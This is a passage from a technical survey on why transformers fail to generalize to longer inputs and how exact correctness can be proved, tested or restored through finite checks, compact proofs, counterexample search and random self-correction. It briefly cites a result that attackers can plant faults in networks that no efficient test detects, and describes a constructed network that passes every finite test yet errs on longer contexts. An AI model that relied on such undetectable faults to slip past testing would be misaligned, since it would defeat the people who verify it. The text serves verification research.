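The most obvious change on longer inputs is that symbols appear in positions the network has never used. If it learns a separate vector for each position, the vector for position 41 gets no training from inputs of 40 symbols. Shintani's extra leading zero isolates this effect because it changes the layout but not the sums. New positions are only part of the explanation, though. When Liu and colleagues shifted positions at random during training, so that the network had seen every position in the test, accuracy on longer sequences improved but was still not perfect. Removing the position encoding had a similar effect.

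Attention also becomes less focused. Suppose that one symbol is relevant and has an attention score of c, while n other symbols have a score of 0. The relevant symbol then receives the share

e^c / (e^c + n)

of the attention. With c = 5, this is 79% among 40 other symbols, 60% among 100 and 13% among 1,000. To keep its share constant, the score would have to grow with the logarithm of n, and training on short inputs gives the network no reason to learn that. Wei blames this dependence on size for the transformers' failure on the multiplication grid.

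Mohsenvand uses the same effect to prove that no finite set of tests can certify a network that reads its own earlier steps, as language models do when they reason in writing. The proof adds one attention head to a network that otherwise looks up every step correctly. The correct state leads by R, and the head raises the score of the wrong state by

4Rk / (e^c + n),

where n is the number of tokens in the context, k is the number of those tokens that are inputs to the automaton, and c is now the score of a fixed token at the start. Suppose the longest test has 1,000 tokens. The proof sets e^c to 3,005, so the head adds at most 4,000R/4,005 in any test, which is just below R, and the network passes. If half the tokens are inputs, the addition exceeds R once the context has more than 3,005 tokens, and the network then chooses the wrong state. A tester who tries longer inputs can always meet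 another network of this kind with a larger c.

Limited numerical precision is a separate problem. When attention averages over n symbols, changing one of them shifts the average by about 1/n. Standard 16-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so beyond roughly 2,000 symbols, two inputs that differ in one symbol can produce the same rounded average. Higher precision raises this limit but does not remove it. Errors can also build up over many steps, which is why Wei's network rounds its cells after every update.

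Parity is especially vulnerable because changing any one bit changes the answer. A network that averages its input has to give opposite answers for k/n and (k + 1)/n, where k is the number of 1s and n is the input length. These averages are 0.1 apart for ten symbols but 0.001 apart for 1,000, so the function from average to answer has to become steeper as the input grows. Deciding whether a string contains more 1s than 0s is much easier, because changing one bit can change the answer only when the counts are almost equal.

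Sensitivity also affects which solutions a learner tends to find. Small changes to a network's parameters spoil a steep function. Henry and colleagues cite work by Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin on sensitive functions, along with later studies, as evidence that some hard-to-learn functions occupy only a small share of parameter space. A bias towards solutions that occupy a large share would then make parity harder to learn, even at lengths where a network can represent it.

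### From RASP to C-RASP

These causes explain individual failures, but they do not predict which tasks transformers will generalize on. To make such predictions, theorists have used RASP, a programming language designed to express what transformers can compute. According to Yang and colleagues, Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalize to longer inputs on a task exactly when a short program solves it in RASP-L, a variant of the language. Zhou and colleagues' experiments supported the conjecture, which treats program length as a measure of how hard the general rule is for a transformer to learn.

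Xinting Huang and colleagues later made the conjecture precise with another variant, C-RASP. A C-RASP program counts how many symbols so far meet some condition, adds or subtracts such counts, and compares the results with constants. For example, it can check whether brackets balance with at most four levels of nesting by testing that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones is between 0 and 4 after every symbol and 0 at the end. These two tests work for a string of any length. Huang and colleagues proved that an idealized learner generalizes to every length on exactly the tasks that C-RASP can express.

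C-RASP has since predicted experimental results well. But the proof, like Gold's notion of learning in the limit, guarantees only that the learner will eventually succeed. It does not give a sufficient training length.

### How long the training strings must be

Suppose a learner receives the correct answer for every string of up to N symbols and knows that some C-RASP program of at most a given size is correct. If N is large enough, every program within that size that fits all the data is correct at all lengths, because there are only finitely many such programs. Earlier work had shown how to calculate such an N for programs with one layer, but Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this for programs with two layers.

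The proof turns equations into strings. The string for 2 × 3 = 6 starts with two x's, followed by three identical blocks, each made of two z's, a y, two marked z's and a marked y. A C-RASP program can check by counting that the blocks have this form. At every plain y, the number of plain z's minus the number of marked z's must equal the number of x's, and at every marked y, the numbers of plain and marked z's must be equal. The total number of plain z's then equals the number of x's times the number of plain y's. Addition is simpler, and a program can combine several equations by joining their strings and checking that each variable has the same count in every equation where it appears.

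For every system of polynomial equations, there is a two-layer program that accepts some string if the equations have a solution in whole numbers, and otherwise rejects everything. If we could calculate from program size a length N such that programs that agree on all strings of up to N symbols agree on every string, we could run this program on all strings up to that length. If it rejected them all, it would match the program that always rejects, and the equations would have no solution. This would decide whether any such system has a solution, which Yuri Matiyasevich proved no algorithm can do. The required N therefore grows faster than any computable function of program size.

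The result applies to idealized transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention, where they can count without limit. If the transformer rounds inside attention too, it can count only up to a threshold, and a sufficient input length can be computed. That length can still be exponential in the size of the program. A program that accepts only a string of exactly 1,000,000 a's needs 20 bits to store that number, but the first string that distinguishes it from a program that rejects everything has a million symbols.

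The computable bound applies to fixed-precision transformers, which cannot compute some simple rules at every length. Henry and colleagues represent such a transformer as an automaton that can never return to a state it has left. Parity requires switching between two states any number of times, so no transformer of this kind computes it at every length. The carry in schoolbook addition also switches between 0 and 1 any number of times, so a fixed-precision transformer without position encodings cannot read two numbers column by column and output every digit correctly at every length. The bounds for this class therefore do not apply to the main example of exact arithmetic, unless the network writes out intermediate steps or has some other structure.

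### Idealized learners and gradient descent

None of these theorems describes how training works in practice. The learner in Yang and colleagues' framework is given every string up to the chosen length and finds a program that fits them all, whereas gradient descent adjusts a model's initial parameters using only a sample. The ten runs by Zhou and colleagues show how much this difference matters, since they all fitted the training lengths equally well but performed differently on longer inputs.

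Yang and colleagues argue that if learning is hard under such favourable conditions, it should be even harder for gradient descent. This holds for guarantees that must cover every two-layer program, but it does not show that gradient descent will fail on a particular task. A learner whose bias happens to suit the task can learn the right rule from strings too short to determine it, as the grid controllers did with three-digit sums.

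Henry and colleagues' guess-and-check learner is closer to real training, because gradient descent may also favor functions that occupy a large share of parameter space. They still call it an imperfect proxy, and note that gradient descent generalizes better than guess and check on some matrix factorization problems.

The researchers also tested their predictions on transformers trained in the usual way. One task was to detect whether every letter of an alphabet had appeared. Tasks that in theory require a larger network needed more and longer training strings, but the size of the trained network made little difference. For a fixed amount of training data, using longer strings often worked better than using more strings. The researchers kept only runs that fitted the training data perfectly and tested them at up to five times the training length. When comparing string length with sample size,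 they highlighted settings that reached 75% accuracy. The experiments support the theory's account of what helps, but that threshold is far below correctness on every input.

### A worked bound

Henry and colleagues compare the trained network with the correct one using a single automaton, which reads a string and moves to a special state as soon as the two networks disagree. The automaton can never return to a state it has left, so its longest chain of moves has a finite length C. Once a string has taken the automaton to the end of a chain, further symbols give no new information.

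With an alphabet of two symbols, at least one of them moves the automaton on from any state that is not final. Each random symbol therefore does so with probability at least 1/2. A random string of K symbols reaches the end of its chain with probability at least

a(K) = P(at least C heads in K tosses of a fair coin).

Let D = B ln|F| + 3 ln(2/δ), the quantity that set the required sample size in Henry and colleagues' bound for inputs from the training distribution. With N random training strings of up to K symbols, their Theorem 4.2 guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the error rate on random strings of up to any greater length is at most

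2D / (N × a(K)).

To bring the error rate below ε, it is therefore enough to have N = (2D/ε) / a(K). For C = 15, this gives:

| Longest training string, K | a(K) | Sample size N, in units of 2D/ε | Symbols, K × N, in the same units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00003 | 32,768 | 491,520 |
| 20 | 0.021 | 48 | 966 |
| 25 | 0.21 | 4.7 | 118 |
| 30 | 0.57 | 1.7 | 52 |
| 40 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 42 |

At length 15, a string is certain to be informative only if all 15 symbols move the automaton on, which has probability 2^−15. At length 30, only 15 of the 30 symbols need to do so, which has probability 0.57. Doubling the length reduces the guaranteed sample size by a factor of about 19,000 and the total number of symbols by a factor of about 9,400. Increasing the length beyond 30 gains little. Below length 15, a(K) is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee at any sample size.

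The value C = 15 is only for illustration. In the theorem, C depends on the number of layers and on how many different numbers the network's arithmetic can represent. Henry and colleagues prove that any such bound has to grow with both. The theory predicts how length and sample size trade off, but at the precision of ordinary training, the constants are too large for it to give realistic values for either.

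The guarantee also covers most long strings, not all. Suppose the trained network is wrong on every string that starts with 15 a's and right on all others. The comparison automaton then has a longest chain of exactly 15 moves, so the theorem applies. At every length of 15 or more, the network is wrong on one random string in 32,768, or 0.003%. This is well within a guarantee of 0.1%, but it amounts to about 4 × 10^25 wrong answers among strings of 100 symbols. Longer training strings do not make the fault easier to find, because the chance that a string starts with 15 a's stays the same.

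Henry and colleagues prove that if two networks agree on every string of up to C symbols, they agree on strings of any length. A complete check of the short strings would therefore find any difference between the networks. With C = 15 and two possible symbols, this means checking only the 32,768 strings of exactly 15 symbols, which cover all the shorter ones because the networks produce an output after each symbol. With random samples, the same length gives only the weakest useful guarantee.

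## How correctness on every input can be proved or restored

Checking every short string can show whether a network is exact at all lengths, but only if there are few enough strings to check. For larger domains, researchers have tried to prove from a network's weights that it is exact, and to find inputs on which it fails. For some functions, a simple procedure can correct the errors of a network that is right on most inputs.

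### Random tests and complete checks

After a network passes N tests, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/N, because a network with a higher error rate p would pass them all with probability (1 − p)^N, which is below 5%. No number of passes brings the bound to zero. If some tests fail, the standard Clopper–Pearson method gives a similar bound. Palumbo and colleagues use this method to measure how often a network departs from a description of its algorithm.

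The bound assumes that the tests are new to the network and come from the distribution of interest. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, cite a network that made no errors on 2.2 million validation examples but made a few on 240,000 new ones. Under the 3/N rule, the expected number of errors on the new examples would have been at most about 0.3. If the network's developers used the validation examples to choose it, the rule did not apply.

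Checking every input, as with the 12,769 pairs modulo 113, leaves no such doubt. At a million sums per second, a complete check would take under three hours for five-digit addition but about three million years for ten-digit addition.

### Finite checks that cover every length

A finite check can cover inputs of any length if each step depends on only a few symbols. Mohsenvand built Sketchpad, the system with certified arithmetic, on this principle. A small vision-language model reads three cells of a worksheet and outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation. Ordinary code writes the results on the sheet and moves the view, and the model keeps no state between steps. In column addition, each of the two numbers contributes a digit or a blank, and a carry is either present or absent, which gives 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 possible views. All the procedures together, including long division and square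 roots, have 2,446 possible views.

Mohsenvand proves in the proof-checking language Lean that the model is exact at every length if and only if it is right on every view that can occur. If the sheet is correct so far, the check has covered the next view, so the model's output is correct and the sheet stays correct. The trained model was correct on all 2,446 views. This approach would not work for a model that also reads its earlier steps, because no finite set of tests can certify such a model.

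The check also has to allow for rounding, which varies with the hardware. On the laptop that ran the model, the correct output led every alternative by at least 3.02 on every view, so it would still score highest if each score shifted by less than 1.51. Processing several views at once shifted no score by more than 1.09. Larger changes can make the output wrong. When Mohsenvand compressed an earlier version of the model to 4-bit numbers, some of the correct output's leads went from +9.4 to −8.9.

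The guarantee covers only the model's part of the work. The Lean proofs do not establish that the surrounding code correctly lays out each problem and moves the view. But because the model has no memory, Mohsenvand does not need the assumptions about memory that Papazov and colleagues rely on to extend their proofs to trained grid controllers.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) applies finite checks to a small attention layer that works alongside a frozen language model. The language model reads statements such as "Maria is the mother of Tom", and the layer combines them to decide whether one person is another's ancestor. The layer stores only yes-or-no facts about pairs of people and can add facts but never remove them, so its behaviour fits in a finite table. One check tests whether the layer ever wrongly answers yes, and another tests whether it finds every true chain of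 ancestors within the allowed number of passes. Of 28 trained layers, 23 had learned the task, and the checks proved all 23 correct for any number of statements, provided that nobody is their own ancestor and the language model reads every statement correctly.

The checks rejected the other five, including one that had been right on all 3,000 random tests. Those tests let the layer run until it stopped changing. It needed two passes for every statement in a chain, so it failed on chains of four or more statements when run for the number of passes used in practice.

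### Compact proofs

Most networks do not break their work into steps that a finite check can cover. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose using knowledge of a network's mechanism to prove a lower bound on its accuracy with less computation than checking every input. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend mainly to the largest number and copy it to the output. Attention to a number grows about 3.4-fold for each increase of 1 in its value.

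There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. The researchers proved that a network of this kind is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other number from the original. Checking the simpler sequences takes about four million times less computation. Proofs that use more of the mechanism are shorter still but guarantee less:

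| Method | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |

The complete check also shows that these networks are not exact. An accuracy of 99.92% leaves about 13,000 sequences wrong.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, proved similar bounds for networks that compose two permutations of five objects. The 120 permutations form the group S5 and make 14,400 pairs. Their *verifier* is a program that calculates a guaranteed accuracy. It takes an interpretation of the trained network and builds an idealized network that follows the interpretation exactly. It calculates how far the correct answer's score leads the others in the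 idealized network, and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. If the correct answer leads by 10 and no score differs by more than 4, the correct answer must still lead by at least 2 in the real network. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pairs for which the idealized lead is large enough to ensure that the real network is correct.

Symmetry makes this faster than running the network on every pair. The idealized network scores a candidate answer only by how it differs from the correct one, so the correct answer has the same lead on every pair, and one run is enough to find that lead. The verifier took 0.75 seconds per network on average, while running all the pairs took 2.20 seconds.

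The verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. In one example, it guaranteed 100%, which proves the network is exact. For roughly half the networks it guaranteed nothing, even though the complete checks found an average accuracy of 100%. Many of these networks did not fit the interpretation, for instance because they lacked some of the neurons it requires. An earlier interpretation of the same kind of network gave no useful bound for any of the 100. A failed proof may therefore reflect a gap in the researchers' understanding rather than an error in the network.

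### How small errors become weak guarantees

A proof has to allow for the worst way in which the differences between a network and its interpretation could combine. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* makes this explicit for networks with many layers. Let ε(l) be a bound on the difference after layer l. If the layer can magnify an existing difference by a factor of at most K, and the interpretation of that layer adds a new error of at most e, then

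ε(l) = K × ε(l − 1) + e.

With K = 2 and e = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after one layer but 10.23 after ten. In the real network, the errors may mostly cancel, but a proof can use this only if someone can show why they cancel. Gross and colleagues had the same problem when they replaced three of a network's matrices with simple approximations. Each approximation was good, but the bound on their combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

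Even a single layer can be hard to bound tightly. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add modulo 59 and get all 3,481 pairs right. In their interpretation, each neuron in the middle layer contributes a rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve. That area gives each candidate answer a score, and the correct answer scores highest. The researchers bounded the error of this approximation from the weights, without running the network on every pair. The bounds were between 0.48 and 0.70 times the typical size of the exact area, while the actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05 times that size. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. These errors partly cancel, but the researchers did not know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently.

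Recent work has made parts of this process more automatic. Gross and colleagues had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to derive a proof from a *crosscoder*, an auxiliary network trained to represent the activity of many layers with one shared set of features. The method gives meaningful bounds for individual layers of a language model with 33 million parameters, but the bound for the whole model is too weak to guarantee anything.

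*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses automated verifiers to bound the difference between a layer of a language model and the simpler network that researchers use to interpret it. Retraining one of these simpler networks with the verifier's bound as part of its loss reduced the bound by about 90%. But each bound covers only one layer and inputs close to a given sentence, such as versions with some words replaced by synonyms. The verifiers cannot yet handle a whole model, let alone all its possible inputs.

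### Searching for counterexamples

One wrong answer proves that a network is not exact. Weiss and colleagues search for such errors in recurrent networks by extracting a finite automaton that imitates the network. They use L\*, an algorithm that learns an automaton through queries about whether particular strings belong to a language and whether the currently proposed automaton is correct. Running the network answers the first kind of query. The second is much harder to answer, because a network and an automaton can agree on every string tried so far and still differ on another.

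To look for a difference, the researchers divide the network's possible internal states into regions, treat each region as one state of a second automaton, and compare that automaton with the L\* automaton. When the two disagree on a string, the network's answer shows which is wrong. If the L\* automaton is wrong, the string goes back to L\* as a counterexample. Otherwise the regions are too coarse, and the method splits one of them. Every counterexample is therefore a string on which the network and the L\* automaton disagree.

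One network trained to recognize simple email addresses was 100% accurate on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", neither of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. Another network correctly classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings as having balanced or unbalanced parentheses. The method found an unbalanced string that this network accepted, and random sampling again found none. The researchers report that such failures were common among networks with perfect training and test accuracy.

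However, a search that finds nothing does not prove exactness, because the network may differ from both automata on some string even if the two automata become identical. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 result that, in some networks, an attacker can plant faults that no efficient test can detect unless the tester can break standard cryptography.

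### Correcting errors without finding them

For some functions, a developer can correct a network's errors without knowing which inputs it gets wrong. In the early 1990s, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to turn a program that is right on most inputs into one that is right on any given input with high probability. Their method works for every function with a *random self-reduction*, a way of calculating the function's value on any chosen input from its values on random inputs.

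Modular addition has a simple correction method. To add x and y modulo 113, we choose two random numbers r and s between 0 and 112, use the network to add x + r and y + s, then subtract r and s from its answer, all modulo 113. For example, suppose the network gets 100 + 20 wrong. If r is 50 and s is 70, the shifted inputs are 37 and 90. If the network correctly answers 14 for these, subtracting 50 and 70 gives 7, the right answer to 100 + 20.

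Whatever x and y are, the shifted pair is equally likely to be any of the 12,769 pairs. If the network is wrong on 5% of all pairs, a single shifted query therefore fails with probability 5%, even if the network always fails on the original pair. To reduce this further, repeat the procedure with new shifts and take the majority answer. With 11 votes, the majority can be wrong only if at least six are wrong, which has probability at most

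Σ C(11, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(11 − k), summed over k from 6 to 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of 11. This comes to 0.0000058, or about 6 in a million. With 21 votes, it is about one in a billion.

On a finite table, enough votes can guarantee the right answer. At most 638 of the 12,769 pairs are wrong, and different shifts always produce different pairs. If the developer uses 1,277 different shifts, at least 639 of the votes must be right, so the majority is correct on every input.

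Random testing is much more useful when combined with this method. Passing about 60 random tests shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. That is very weak evidence that the mechanism is correct on every input, but if the rate is below 5%, 11 votes will almost certainly give the right answer to any chosen problem.

Both numbers need to be shifted. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a version in which the program does the shifting itself, by calculating x + u and y − u for a random u and then adding the results. This works if the errors are scattered at random, as they assume. But a network that fails whenever its first input is 7 would get x + u wrong for every u when x is 7, even though it is wrong on only 0.9% of pairs. Calculating the shifts outside the network avoids this, but for addition the surrounding program must then already be able to add, which makes the network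 largely unnecessary.

Self-correction is more useful when the shifts are easier than the task. For multiplication modulo n, we can use the identity

xy = (x − r)(y − s) + (x − r)s + r(y − s) + rs.

The network does the four multiplications on the right, and the surrounding program only has to add and subtract. Because r and s are random, each multiplication involves a uniformly random pair. If the network is wrong on 1% of random pairs, the probability that at least one of the four products is wrong is at most 4%. If the calculation is repeated 11 times with independent choices of r and s, the majority answer is wrong with probability less than two in a million.

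The Neural GPU that multiplied random 100-digit numbers well but failed on 2 × 2 with leading zeros looks like a good candidate for this method. Working modulo 10^100, the method would replace 2 × 2 with four products of random numbers of up to 100 digits. The network would still have to multiply those random numbers accurately, so the method would not help with numbers much longer than those the network already handles reliably.

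### Which functions allow self-correction

Random self-reductions rely on structure in the function. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) illustrates this with Richard Lipton's example of a program P that should return its input unchanged. For any input x and a random r, P(x + r) − P(r) equals x as long as P is correct on both x + r and r. The same formula works for any linear function, and similar methods work for low-degree polynomials.

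Products of permutations also have a random self-reduction, although the order of the permutations matters. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) uses it for a chain g₁g₂…gₙ. It draws random permutations h₀, h₁, …, hₙ and replaces each gᵢ with

hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ gᵢ hᵢ,

where h⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes h. In the new product, each hᵢ between two neighbours meets its own inverse and cancels, which leaves h₀⁻¹(g₁g₂…gₙ)hₙ. Undoing h₀ and hₙ recovers the original product. The surrounding program calculates each new permutation separately, while the network does the harder work of multiplying the whole chain.

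*Ceiling of a Task* also shows how random self-reductions can prove that a task is hard on average. If simple circuits did well enough on random chains, self-correction would turn them into simple circuits that are right on every chain. The paper assumes that no such circuits exist, so simple circuits must also fail on a substantial share of random chains.

According to *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013), some of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory also have random self-reductions. For NP-complete problems, the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, there is strong evidence against the kind of reduction that fixes all its queries in advance, because it would overturn a widely held assumption in complexity theory.

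*Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) presents a system that searches for new reductions by fitting equations to a program's outputs on random inputs and then trying to verify the equations. One version also uses language models to suggest which related inputs to query. But many practical tasks have no obvious algebraic structure. In Go, for example, no known method can work out the best move in a chosen position from the best moves in random positions.

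The error rate also has to be low on the distribution from which the method draws its queries, which for modular addition is the uniform distribution. A network trained mostly on small numbers might have a low average loss on its training distribution but be wrong on more than half of all pairs, and majority voting could then make its answers worse. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the approach to some other distributions, but this requires assumptions about the correct function and the distribution of inputs. They assume nothing about how the network works or where its faults are, so their method can neutralize even faults that nobody can detect.

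### The network and the corrected system

Self-correction leaves the network's weights unchanged, so the network that gets 5% of sums wrong still gets the same sums wrong when queried directly. Only the larger system, which includes the random shifts and the vote, is reliable on every input. It still has a small chance of error unless it uses enough different shifts to guarantee a correct majority.

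Successful correction also does not show that the network contains a rule for addition, since it would work just as well on a stored table of sums with 5% of its entries altered. If a necessity theorem applies to the corrected system, the structure it requires might lie partly in the surrounding program, so the theorem would not show how much of it the network has learned.
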